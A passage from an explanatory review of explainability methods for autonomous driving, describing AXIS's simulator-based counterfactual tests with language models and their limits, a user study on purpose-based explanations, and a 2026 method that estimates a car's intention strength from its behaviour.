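1. It removes the vehicle that cut in. The car now stays in its lane, so the lane change was a response to that vehicle.
2. It puts the vehicle back and makes the car stay in its lane. The result is less safe and less efficient, which gives a reason for changing lanes.
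3. It checks a third vehicle, finds that it was giving way, and concludes that it had no influence.

AXIS then combines these results into an answer in ordinary language. In tests on ten driving scenes with five language models, its explanations scored at least 7.7% higher for correctness than those the same models gave without the simulator. However, the scores came from another language model rather than from people. AXIS also did badly when a driver behaved irrationally or when a building hid a relevant vehicle, because the language models rarely tested those possibilities.

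Overdetermination could be a problem here too, because the method removes only one vehicle at a time. If two vehicles were each enough to make the car change lanes, both might look irrelevant.

The first two steps in the example produce different kinds of explanation. Removing the other vehicle identifies what the car responded to, while making the car stay in its lane shows what changing lanes achieved. People seem to prefer the second kind. Gyevnar and colleagues asked 382 people to rate explanations of driving, and the participants rated those that cited a purpose above those that described how a different situation would have changed the car's actions. The study tested what people find convincing, so it doesn't show which explanations are more accurate.

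*Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) explains driving in terms of purpose. Its method uses records of a car's behaviour to estimate the probability that the car will fulfil some desire, such as avoiding a collision, and treats this probability as the strength of the car's intention. A resulting explanation might be that the car braked because it had a strong intention to avoid collisions. But the probability can also be high because the desire is easy to fulfil, as on an empty road, where almost any way of driving avoids a collision. Montese therefore proposes comparing the estimate with the highest probability the car could have achieved by choosing its actions for that purpose.
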